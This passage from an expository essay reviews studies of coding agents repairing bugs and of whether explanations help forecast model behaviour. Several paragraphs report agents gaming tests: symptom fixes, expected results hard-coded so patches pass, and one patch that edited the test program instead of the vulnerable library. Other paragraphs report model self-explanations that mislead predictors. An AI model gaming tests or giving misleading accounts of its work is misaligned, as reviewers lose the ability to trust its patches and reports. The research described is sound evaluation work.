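| Line 4: price = price − discount / 10 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| After line 4: if price is below 0, price = 8 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

Only the first change removes the fault. The other two are symptom fixes, which stop a failure from showing but leave the fault that causes it in place. The third change is worse than the second, because a child who is a member now pays 8 while other children pay 6.

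A search can find the right change without anyone understanding the failure. A program that tried every whole number in line 1 would arrive at 2, because only 2 makes the member's price 8. GenProg, an early repair tool, searched in roughly this way, mutating and recombining code until the tests passed. But if the only test were that the price must not be negative, any discount from 0 to 10 would pass, so the search could return a number other than 2.

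Tests for security repairs are often nearly this weak. A vulnerability report usually comes with an input that crashes the program, and many repair tools accept any patch that stops that crash. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for a video library that stopped a crash by changing the program that tests the library, leaving the library itself as vulnerable as before.

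### Security patches that pass every test

Most recent repair tools are coding agents, in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it submits a patch. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) tried several on 178 vulnerabilities in 30 open-source projects. The two best were Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and Kumushi, which the researchers built. Both used the language model GPT-5.2.

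Their standard for a plausible patch was fairly strict. The patch had to stop the reported crash, pass the project's own tests, and stop every related crash that an automatic search found in 12 hours of varying the original input. Codex produced plausible patches for 153 vulnerabilities and Kumushi for 152, so the two agents did about equally well by this standard.

Three raters with experience in security research then worked out the cause of each crash and judged the patches without knowing which agent had written them. By majority vote, 57 of the 305 plausible patches, or 19 per cent, were symptom fixes. Codex wrote 34 of these and Kumushi 23. Any two raters agreed on a little over 80 per cent of the patches, so the exact count is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

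Kumushi generates many variants of the crashing input, records which functions run before each crash, and gives the language model the 20 functions most strongly linked to the failure. On the 144 vulnerabilities where both agents had a plausible patch, the raters preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, Kumushi also used nearly five times as much text per vulnerability as Codex and had guidelines on what makes a good fix, so the list of functions may not fully explain the preference.

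In one case, Codex produced the right explanation but didn't base its fix on it. A program for reading audio files assumed that the sound data in each block came in whole multiples of a certain size, and a malformed file made it write past the end of its memory. Codex's reasoning included the right check, rejecting such files when they were opened. Codex then read more of the surrounding code, dropped most of that check, and put a guard around each write instead.

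Codex, rather than Kumushi, removed the fault behind a crash in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The crash happened while a Ruby program was running, but the fault was in the compiler. It had replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after setting the address of a jump, so the jump landed in the middle of an instruction. Codex wrote its own tool to display the compiled instructions, found the one-byte error and repaired the compiler. Kumushi had no evidence connecting the compiler to the crash, so it added a check where the program crashed.

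Ordinary bugs usually come with better tests, but some passing patches are still wrong. *EviACT* (2026), which introduces another repair agent, reports a manual check of 100 patches that had passed every test. Of these, 78 were correct and 12 worked only for the cases in the tests, for example because the agent had hard-coded the expected result. The available evidence wasn't enough to classify the other 10.

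### Repairs at the wrong level

An agent can find the right file and see what is going wrong, yet change the wrong part of the program. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 attempts by 19 agents at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are real bug reports from 12 Python projects. A patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. Fifty-five of the tasks were not solved by any agent. For 12 of these, the developers' own repair had changed at most ten lines of a single file, and people who rated the tasks had expected each to take less than an hour.

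The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the 12 failures to changes made at the wrong level. One of these tasks concerned matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which doubles a chart's resolution on some high-definition screens. When users saved a chart, the program stored the doubled value, then doubled it again when they loaded the chart. A resolution of 200 became 400, then 800. The developers repaired this with three lines that store the original value. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that deal with displays.

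These 12 tasks were selected because every agent failed them, so they can't show how common the mistake is. Newer agents may also solve some of them. The comparison also depends on the developers having chosen the right level, which is a reasonable assumption for the matplotlib bug but not always obvious. Still, other researchers have found the same problem. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a failure category for patches at the wrong layer, such as patches that change a program's outputs when its inputs are at fault.

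Many of the failed patches had passed tests that the agents wrote for themselves. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, point out that an agent's test can share the misunderstanding behind its patch. They therefore ran each test on the program with and without the patch, and gave no credit to a test that passed both times, since it couldn't have detected the fault. An agent that used this check, and decided where to look next based on the results, solved 264 of the 500 tasks. Eight separate attempts at each task solved 234 and took about twice as many steps.

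The check catches tests that have nothing to do with the fault, but it can miss a misunderstanding shared by the fix and the test. Suppose an agent working on the cinema's program thinks members should pay 5. It sets the discount to 5 and writes a test that expects a price of 5. That test fails on the old program and passes on the new one, so it gets full credit, and members now pay too little.

### Guards that leave the fault in place on purpose

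A symptom fix can be the right choice while developers are still looking for the fault. CodeMechanic, the tool that Zheng and colleagues built, writes temporary guards against one kind of memory error. Just before the program uses an address p to read or write s bytes, the guard checks whether

p < b or p + s > e

where b and e are the start and end of the memory the program is supposed to use. If either condition is true, the program stops. An attacker can then still make the program crash, but can't use this error to take control of it.

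To write such a guard, the tool has to identify the address and the two limits correctly, but it doesn't have to work out how the address came to be wrong. The cinema could also refuse to sell any ticket with a price below zero. This would annoy members, but it would never make a child pay 8 for a ticket that should cost 4. A guard only catches errors that break its rule, though. If the programmer had typed 5 instead of 2, members would pay 5, and the guard would allow the sale because the price is above zero.

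Zheng and colleagues compared the tool's plausible patches with the developers' permanent repairs and found that 17 of 51 were equivalent. In some cases, then, the developers also wanted only a check at the point of failure, so it is risky to call a patch a symptom fix just because it is close to the crash.

### Giving agents an account of the failure

The security study suggests that agents make better repairs when they have better information about a failure, but it changed several things at once. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, ran a cleaner experiment. Their tool, FORECAST, compares failing runs of a program with passing ones and writes a short account of how they differ, which they call a cause chain. It doesn't use a language model. It works as follows:

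1. Run the failing tests, along with passing tests that use some of the same code. Record details such as which conditions were true, where the program set and used each variable, and which functions it called.
2. In each function that both failing and passing runs reach, find the details that best separate the two. Also note any calls that only failing runs make.
3. Score each of these details and drop the weak ones.
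4. List up to ten of the strongest in the order in which they happen, and add the list to the bug report.

The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

score = (e_f × n_p − e_p × n_f) / √((e_f + e_p) × (e_f + n_f) × (n_p + e_p) × (n_p + n_f))

The letters mean the same as in the Ochiai formula, with details in place of lines, and n_p is the number of passing cases without the detail. In the cinema's two failing and four passing tests, being a member scores (2 × 4 − 0) / √(2 × 2 × 4 × 4) = 1. Suppose another function checks whether it is the weekend, and both members and one other customer happened to buy their tickets on a Saturday. The weekend scores 6 / √72 = 0.71. FORECAST normally keeps details that score 0.6 or more, so the weekend would also enter the chain. The discount of 20 would not, because it was the same in every run.

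Smytzek and colleagues' own example has similar flaws. A small calculator adds when it should subtract, so it gives 5 for 2 − 3. The chain correctly includes a call to the subtraction code that happens only in a failing run. It leaves out the faulty line because a passing test, 1 − 0, also runs that line and gets the right answer, since adding 0 gives the same result as subtracting it. The only detail with a perfect score is that the left side of a multiplication was a single number. This was true in the failing run and false in the passing run it was compared with, but it is unrelated to the fault.

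Despite such flaws, the chains helped a great deal. Smytzek and colleagues took all 300 bug reports, or issues, in SWE-bench Lite, another set from 12 Python projects, and had five agents attempt each one with and without its chain. Each agent ran on two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, for a total of 6,000 attempts. With the chains, the share of issues solved rose from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent with Haiku and from 31.2 to 56.1 per cent with Qwen. Every agent did significantly better with either model. In all, the agents gained 758 solutions with the chains and lost 48 that they had found without them.

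An issue counted as solved if the patch passed the developers' tests, so the patches were only known to be plausible. One of the researchers compared two samples of 50 patches with the developers' repairs and judged 43 correct in one sample and 45 in the other. When an agent had solved an issue both with and without the chain, its two patches were about equally likely to be correct. When it had solved an issue only with the chain, 40 of 44 patches were correct. The chains therefore seem to have led to many more correct repairs without much changing the proportion of incorrect ones, although the researcher knew which patches had been made with a chain.

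FORECAST had access to the developers' tests, which also decided whether the agents had succeeded. Three of the five agents never saw these tests, so the chain might have leaked the answers. But RepairAgent could run the same tests at any time, and it improved more than any other agent, from 133 issues to 268 with Haiku.

### What in the chain helped

Smytzek and colleagues also replaced the chain with other information. The table gives the results for mini-SWE-agent with Qwen. This agent is very simple and doesn't see the developers' tests. The figures for no diagnosis and for the full chain are averages of three runs.

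| What the agent received with the bug report | Issues solved, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 118 |
| Chain from another issue in the same project | 119 |
| Locations from the chain, without the details | 125 |
| Ten functions most strongly correlated with the failure | 126 |
| Full chain, with its causes shuffled | 150 |
| Failing tests and their output | 150 |
| Full chain | 198 |
| Full chain, followed by the failing tests and their output | 234 |

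The chain from another issue was about as long as the right one and looked just as technical, but it was useless. So the agent wasn't doing better merely because it had more text to read or a hint that a diagnosis existed. Neither locations nor a list of suspicious functions helped much, which fits what Parnin and Orso found when they gave students ranked lines of code. The agent needed to know what was different about the failing run at those places, such as which condition was false or which value the program used.

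The order of the causes also mattered a lot. Shuffling them removed 60 per cent of the improvement, even though the agent still had every one. The shuffled version also lacked the words "LEADS TO", which had linked the causes in the original chain, so the change in wording could have been responsible. But when Smytzek and colleagues kept the order and wrote "THEN" instead, the agent solved 197 issues. Apparently it helped the agent to be able to follow the run from its start to the failure.

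This falls far short of showing that the chain was a correct causal explanation. FORECAST only finds details that correlate with failure. It doesn't change a detail to check whether the failure disappears, as delta debugging does, or test whether one cause brings about the next. Most issues had only one failing test, which makes it easy to find a detail that separates it perfectly from the passing tests. In 91 per cent of the issues, at least one detail perfectly separated failing from passing tests.

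About half of the chains inspected by hand contained no cause near the fault. Only 16 chains in one sample of 50 and 12 in the other included a cause on the way to the fault, and another 9 in each sample mentioned the right file but a different part of it. Yet the improvement hardly depended on whether the chain came near the fault. With Haiku, the success rate rose by 23.7 percentage points on issues where the chain named a file the developers had changed, and by 20.7 points on the rest. Smytzek and colleagues think the chain helps by showing which code the failing test uses and where its behaviour starts to differ. This is plausible because an agent with this information has much less code to read before it can work out the rest.

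The experiment did not include a chain that described the right code but gave the wrong condition as the cause. An agent would find such a chain harder to dismiss than one from another issue, which describes different code and is easy to ignore. The results therefore don't show that a wrong diagnosis is harmless.

The benefit may also be smaller for stronger agents. Haiku and Qwen both ran without extended reasoning, and a better model might reconstruct much of the chain itself. The repairs are public, so a chain may sometimes have led a model to reproduce a repair from its training data.

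A tool that does test causes helped developers less. *Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2020) describes Holmes, a program that makes small changes to the input of a failing test until the test passes. In the paper's example, a program should accept hexadecimal numbers that start with either 0x or 0X. It rejects 0Xfade, but Holmes finds that it accepts 0xfade, which shows that the capital X is the problem. In an experiment, 37 developers identified the cause of a fault 86 per cent of the time with Holmes and 80 per cent without it. Because they already did well without Holmes, the small difference doesn't show that experiments are less useful than observed differences.

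### False claims in agents' reasoning

An agent's explanation can be about the right code and still be wrong. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger repairs, by four open-weight models that write out their reasoning before each step. With the help of a language model, the researchers extracted 76,537 checkable claims from this reasoning, about 191 per attempt, such as what a function returns or what the task requires. An AI agent then checked each claim against the original code and its documentation. The researchers estimated this agent's mistakes by hand and, after allowing for them, found that at least 9.6 per cent of the claims were false.

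Successful repairs did not require a wholly correct understanding. Of the 212 successful attempts, 205 (96.7 per cent) contained at least one false claim, and the two attempts with the most false claims, 128 each, both succeeded. Some of these claims did no harm because the agent corrected them in time. For instance, one attempt included the false claim that a library treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, which the model corrected after running a check that failed. Other false claims were about code that the patch never relied on.

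The other 188 attempts failed. Wang and colleagues worked out what was wrong with each patch, then searched the agent's reasoning for false claims that could explain it. They found at least one in 127 attempts, for a total of 182. These made up about one in 26 of the false claims in the failed attempts, so a reviewer with a list of all the false claims would still not know which ones to worry about.

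One task was to stop ordinary forum users from creating reserved tags. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether capital letters should matter and wrote "Probably exact", meaning that only an exact match should count. But the forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could type LOCKED and get the reserved tag "locked".

To test whether such claims mattered, Wang and colleagues went back to the point just before the agent submitted its patch. They sent the agent a message correcting the claim and asked it to revise the patch. In 162 of 182 cases (89 per cent), the agent repaired the defect linked to the claim, usually with a small change. Only 21 of these corrections led to a complete solution, because many patches had other defects and the tests often didn't cover the repaired one.

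Wang and colleagues conclude that the false claims caused the defects. That is likely in many cases, but the experiment is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers chose each claim after working out how to repair the patch, and correcting it gave the agent a fact directly relevant to the defect. That fact could help the agent even if the false claim hadn't contributed to the original mistake. A useful control would have pointed out the defective code without correcting the claim.

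Only 5.5 per cent of claims about the task itself were false, compared with 13.5 per cent of claims about how the existing code works. But false claims about the task made up roughly a sixth of all false claims and a third of those linked to defects. This makes sense, because an agent that misunderstands the code may get an error message when it runs the program, but it will usually get the result it expects if it has misunderstood what people want.

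A correct explanation doesn't guarantee a working repair either. In 61 of the failed attempts, the researchers found no false claim linked to a defect. One agent wrote a new file by hand in patch format and declared that it had 77 lines when it had 81. The submitted file was cut short and the program wouldn't build, although nothing in the agent's reasoning about the task was wrong.

### Which parts had to be right

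The successful repairs in these studies rarely depended on a complete and accurate explanation. A chain could help without reaching the fault or establishing what caused what, and an agent could be wrong about dozens of things and still succeed, as long as it was right about whatever the patch relied on. A programmer who repairs the cinema's program by setting line 1 to 2 needs to know that the discount should be 2 and how the rest of the code uses it, but can be entirely mistaken about how the 20 got there.

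The code shows how the program uses the discount, but a person has to supply the intended value, for example by writing a test that expects members to pay 8. Blind search can therefore repair the program when the tests are good, but it is nearly useless when the only requirement is that the program shouldn't crash.

It also suggests an easier way to review a patch than checking everything its author believed. A reviewer can start from the change and ask what would have to be true for it to work. The patch for the forum compares tags exactly as users type them, so it works only if the forum also stores them as typed. A reviewer could have checked this by typing LOCKED into the tag box.

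## Testing whether an explanation improves forecasts

Repair agents did better with an explanation of the failure they were repairing, but not with an explanation of a different failure. Researchers can test other explanations similarly by having the same forecaster predict the same outcome from the case description alone, from the description with the explanation written for that case, and from the description with an explanation written for another case. Each forecast needs a fresh start, because a forecaster who has read an explanation can't forget it.

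Let D, M and O be the average loss (for example, the average error) with the description alone, with the matching explanation and with the other case's explanation. The test compares them in two ways:

gain over the description = D − M

gain over another case's explanation = O − M

| D − M | O − M | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The explanation contains useful information about this case |
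| Positive | About zero | Explanations of this kind help, whichever case they come from |
| About zero | Positive | The matching explanation adds nothing, and the wrong one misleads |
| About zero | About zero | Neither explanation makes forecasts more accurate |
| Negative | Any | The matching explanation makes forecasts worse |

If the other case is very similar to this one, its explanation may be nearly as true of this case as the matching explanation, and O − M will then be small even if both explanations are good.

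### Forecasting machine-learning experiments

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to 336 planned experiments, each measuring how one change to a machine-learning model affected its performance. Beforehand, an AI agent explained what the change should do and why. A language model then forecast the result twice with each kind of information, and the researchers finalized all the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Of the experiments, 120 used small artificial problems, 72 involved predicting which chemicals are active in toxicity tests (from the Tox21 collection), and 144 used ordinary tables of data, such as house prices.

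One toxicity experiment was designed to describe each molecule by larger fragments. The agent expected the model's AUC to fall by 0.010 because the model would confuse some fragments with others. With a different random seed, the agent expected the same change to raise the AUC by 0.012 because larger fragments would capture more of the molecule's ring structure. In the first case, the AUC fell by 0.020. The average forecast for that case was −0.003 with the description alone, −0.013 with the matching explanation and +0.001 with the other explanation. The errors were therefore 0.017, 0.007 and 0.021, which makes D − M 0.010 and O − M 0.014. The AUC also fell in the second case, even though the agent had given a plausible reason for it to rise.

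The advantage disappeared over all 72 toxicity experiments:

| Information given to the forecaster | Average error | Average disagreement between its two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0206 | 0.0100 |
| Matching explanation | 0.0204 | 0.0036 |
| Another case's explanation | 0.0202 | 0.0041 |

The 95 per cent interval for the effect on error runs from a reduction of 0.003 to an increase of about the same size, so the explanations might have cut the error by up to 15 per cent without the study being able to confirm it. When a related language model made new forecasts with and without the same explanations, its average error was 0.0202 with them and 0.0182 without.

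The explanations produced no confirmed gain over the description in the other two settings either. On the artificial problems, one measure of error was significantly lower with the matching explanation than with an explanation from another case, but not significantly lower than with the description alone. The explanations also made the forecaster's stated uncertainty less useful. The forecaster gave ranges that should have contained the change in accuracy 80 per cent of the time. The explanations doubled the width of these ranges but raised the share of outcomes inside them only from 59 to 61 per cent.

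When Ning and colleagues averaged each pair, forecasts from the description alone had an average error of 0.0837 on the tables of data, while always forecasting no change would have given 0.0834. A program had also sorted each explanation into a standard form before the forecaster saw it, and 78 of the 144 forms were empty. The researchers later gave the second forecaster the full texts and still found no gain.

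The agents' own predictions were not much better. On the artificial problems, they predicted a direction 111 times, and 109 of those predictions were of improvement. They were right 65 times, while always predicting improvement would have been right 64 times.

### Why agreement can look like understanding

In the toxicity experiments, the explanations cut the disagreement between repeated forecasts by 64.5 per cent. Explanations from other cases cut it by 59.1 per cent, and neither kind made much difference to the error. A researcher who didn't yet know the outcomes could easily have taken the closer agreement as a sign that the forecaster now understood the experiments.

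Suppose the true change is −2. Without an explanation, a forecaster predicts 0.5 the first time and 1.5 the second, so the two forecasts differ by 1 and their average error is 3. The forecaster then reads an explanation that includes a prediction of 1.2, and predicts 1.2 both times. The two forecasts now agree, but their average error has risen to 3.2.

Something like this probably happened here, because the explanations came with numerical predictions. In a follow-up, Ning and colleagues gave the second forecaster only those numbers, and disagreement fell from 0.0043 to 0.0025. They also kept the numbers but replaced the reasons with those from another case, which made no detectable difference to the error.

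### A control with a known mechanism

Perhaps the forecaster couldn't have used even a good explanation. To check this, Ning and colleagues made 20 pairs of artificial tasks. In one task of each pair, the answer depended linearly on the inputs, and in the other it depended on their squares. The planned change was to give the model the squares as extra inputs. This raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on average in the tasks based on squares and lowered it by 1.1 in the linear ones. The researchers revealed which kind of task it was in a note, but not in the description.

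With the description alone, the average error was 6.4 points. Guessing would do about as well, since using any single forecast between −1.1 and 11.4 for both tasks in a typical pair gives a total error of 12.5 points, or 6.25 per task. The true note cut the error to 3.8. A false note, which described the other task in the pair, raised it to 8.2. So D − M was 2.6 points and O − M was 4.4, both clearly above zero.

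Disagreement among the forecasts rose from 0.77 to 1.28 points with the true note and fell to 0.67 with the false one. Anyone who judged the notes by how consistent they made the forecasts would have preferred the false one.

The control shows that the test can detect a valuable explanation, at least when the second forecaster makes the forecasts, as it did here. But the note practically settled whether the change would help. An agent's explanation of a real experiment will rarely be so decisive, and the test could easily miss a smaller benefit.

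### Explanations that give away the answer

The same test works for forecasting the behaviour of an AI model. Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict what the explained system will do. One difficulty is that the explanation may contain the answer. If a model is asked what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and explains that they are likely to be exhausted, anyone can guess that it chose "exhaustion".

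Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They used a language model as the predictor and tested it with the question alone, with the explanation alone, and with both. If the explanation alone was enough to predict the answer, they counted it as leaking. They then calculated

score = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the rest)

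where the gain is the accuracy with both the question and the explanation, minus the accuracy with the question alone.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the predictor is right 60 times with the question alone and 90 times with the explanation added, a gain of 33 percentage points. On the other ten, its correct answers fall from six to five when the explanation is added, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises 29 points, from 66 to 95 per cent, but the corrected score is only about 12.

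The correction reversed the ranking of two sets of explanations for commonsense questions. The predictor got 92.3 per cent of the answers right with one model's explanations and 90.1 per cent with explanations written by people. But the corrected score was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones. When Hase and colleagues asked people to rate explanations, leaking was the strongest predictor of a high rating.

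A weakness of the correction is that a few explanations can determine half the score. In the invented example, two more mistakes among the ten explanations that don't leak would lower the score from 12 to 2. This is a concern because about 97 per cent of the human explanations in one of the two datasets leaked.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, mostly avoided the problem by testing explanations on new questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there.

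Chen and colleagues found that when an explanation implied an answer to a new yes-or-no question, GPT-4 gave that answer between 81 and 84 per cent of the time. To check the method, they forced a model to explain an answer it had not chosen, and the share of correct predictions dropped from 83 to 38 per cent. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model's answers. The study did not test how well readers could predict the answers without explanations, and they might have predicted many of them anyway.

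### Models' explanations of themselves

Newer studies compare predictions made with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and language models as predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test on 18 language models, with five language models as predictors. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. The predictor saw the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicted how the same model would answer for another patient. The second patient usually came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The test used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets.

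Because a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, they measured

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, it supplies 6 of the 20 points still available, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. All 18 models' explanations raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

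Most of this benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained in all five families. The normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for the Gemma 3 family.

The remaining difference was statistically significant, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but the other model was explaining its own answer, which it may have reached for different reasons. A model that weighs age heavily may also mention age in its explanations, without any special ability to observe its own reasoning.

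Averages also hide some bad explanations. For the ten models with published figures, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

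### Readings of a model's internal activity

A model's own account might leave out what influenced it, so researchers have built tools that read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three such tools help a predictor. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes each activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into features with short labels.

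An AI agent first looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code picked a random number using two inputs named "max" and "min", but the result could be higher than "max". When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

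The predictor then read the original conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma 3, none of the tools improved the AUC of any of the three predictors:

| Information given to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
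| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had one.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had correctly identified where the name came from.

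Karvonen and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. The descriptions therefore showed which ideas were active when the behaviour occurred, but the predictor still had to guess what would happen if the prompt changed.

This is good evidence against relying on such tools to explain simple behaviour that a reader can already see, but weaker evidence about cases where the cause isn't visible in the conversation. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can try the edit. The tools are most useful when nobody can do that. The researchers would treat causal claims based on the tools as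 only suggestive until the tools pass tests like this one.

One study found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. The researchers trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and trained each to predict the other's from the same data. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who measured written explanations rather than yes-or-no predictions after special training.

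### What the test can miss

A forecast test measures how much an explanation helps a particular forecaster. In the control with the squares, the researchers left out of the description a statistic that would have revealed the curve. If they had included it, a competent forecaster could have worked out the mechanism, and the true note would have helped little, despite being just as true.

The opposite can happen when an explanation is too hard to use. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, which determine everything the model does but don't help a human reader. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. It is therefore best to test an explanation on the people or programs that will use it, and on at least one stronger forecaster.

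Randomness in the system also limits the score. If a model's answers to the same question vary between runs, no explanation can make them fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated a maximum normalised gain of 78 per cent for the model Qwen3-32B. Its actual gain was 36 per cent, so randomness accounted for only part of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

A false explanation can also pass this test. "All birds can fly" predicts a model's answers perfectly if every new question is about sparrows, gulls or robins. Similarly, a doctor who believed Semmelweis's theory that decaying matter caused puerperal fever would have correctly forecast that washing with chlorine would save lives. More trials of chlorine would only have produced more correct forecasts. To distinguish his theory from the germ theory, someone would have had to forecast the effect of a wash that removed the decaying matter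 and its smell but left the bacteria alive.

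## Judging a claim that a model explains its system

Because a false explanation can forecast well, as Semmelweis's did, someone faced with a claim that a model explains its system has to check more than its forecasts. Five questions help, in this order:

1. What exactly is the model supposed to explain?
2. Which parts of the model stand for which parts of the system?
3. What should people find if they look inside the system?
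4. What should happen under interventions that nobody used to build the model?
5. Which rival accounts fit the evidence equally well?

The order is roughly from least effort to most. Anyone can find out what a model is for, and what its parts stand for, by reading the paper that presents it. Looking inside the system or intervening on it takes more work. After finding a good rival account, people often go back and do more of both, because the most useful experiment is one that would come out differently if the rival were true.

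### What the parts of a model stand for

When people move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, at some point the fingers switch to moving in mirror image. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with an equation for φ, which measures how far apart the two fingers are in their cycles:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

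Mirror movement is φ = 0 and parallel movement is φ = π. A small wobble ε around parallel movement changes at a rate of (a − 4b)ε, so it dies away only if b is more than a quarter of a. If a is 1 and b falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the fingers speed up, the wobble starts to grow once b drops below 0.25, and the fingers switch to mirror movement. A wobble around mirror movement always dies away, which fits the fact that people who start in mirror movement don't switch.

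In 2011 Kaplan and Craver applied to this equation their test of whether a model's variables match the real mechanism. Neither a nor b stands for anything in particular in the brain, nerves or muscles, so in their view the equation describes the switch without explaining it. Whether that is fair depends on what the equation is meant to explain. Researchers can use it to work out what would happen at other speeds, which gives it some explanatory value on Woodward's account, but they can't use it to work out what would happen if a surgeon cut one of the nerves.

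In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave a reason why an explanation can sometimes leave out a system's parts. He distinguished three levels of explanation, using a shop's cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. It adds prices because addition suits the rules of shopping, such as the rule that the order of the goods shouldn't affect the bill. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, such as adding the digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the wheels or circuits that carry out the procedure. Someone can understand why the register adds without knowing anything about its wheels or circuits.

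Mazviita Chirimuuta made a similar objection to Kaplan and Craver in 2014. One of her examples is normalisation, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the total input to its neighbourhood:

response = input / (σ + total input)

If a neuron receives 10 units out of a total of 100, and the constant σ is 10, its response is 10/(100 + 10), or 0.09. If the light becomes ten times brighter, the response is 100/(1,000 + 10), or 0.10, so the response still reflects the pattern but barely changes with brightness. Neuroscientists have found this relationship in monkeys' vision and in fruit flies' sense of smell, and different circuits seem to produce it. It is useful because a neuron's firing rate is limited. Chirimuuta argues that this benefit explains why different circuits compute the same thing, which a wiring diagram of any one of them would not explain.

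She is right that this is an explanation, but it answers a different question from Kaplan and Craver's. Someone who wants to know how a fly's neurons do the division still needs the circuit. Even at Marr's most abstract level, the model has to correspond to something in the system, because the formula is wrong if the neurons' inputs don't combine that way. We can reasonably ask anyone who offers an explanation to list what in the model corresponds to what in the system, and treat whatever the list leaves out as unexplained.

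### Two gearboxes that behave alike

In *Gears vs Behavior*, John Wentworth imagines a sealed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams train models on records of how the crank and the wheel turn, and the best model predicts the wheel's motion extremely well. But the model would be the same whether the box contained three gears in a row or five.

The arithmetic of gears shows why. Each pair of meshing gears reverses the direction of rotation and changes the speed by the ratio of their teeth. For three gears with N₁, N₂ and N₃ teeth,

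wheel speed / crank speed = (−N₁/N₂) × (−N₂/N₃) = N₁/N₃

Suppose a closed box connects a crank to a wheel through a row of either three or five gears. The tooth counts of the middle gears cancel out when calculating the wheel's speed, so if the first gear has 20 teeth and the last has 40, the wheel turns in the same direction as the crank at half the speed in both cases. No one could tell how many gears the box has from more records of the crank and wheel, but anyone could open it and count them.

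Wentworth's test for a model of a system's inside is whether opening the system could refute the model even if it were right about everything visible from outside. "There are five gears" passes this test, and the trained model fails it. Passing makes a claim worth checking but is no evidence that the claim is true. A confident but unchecked account of the inside deserves no more trust than a black box with the same predictive record.

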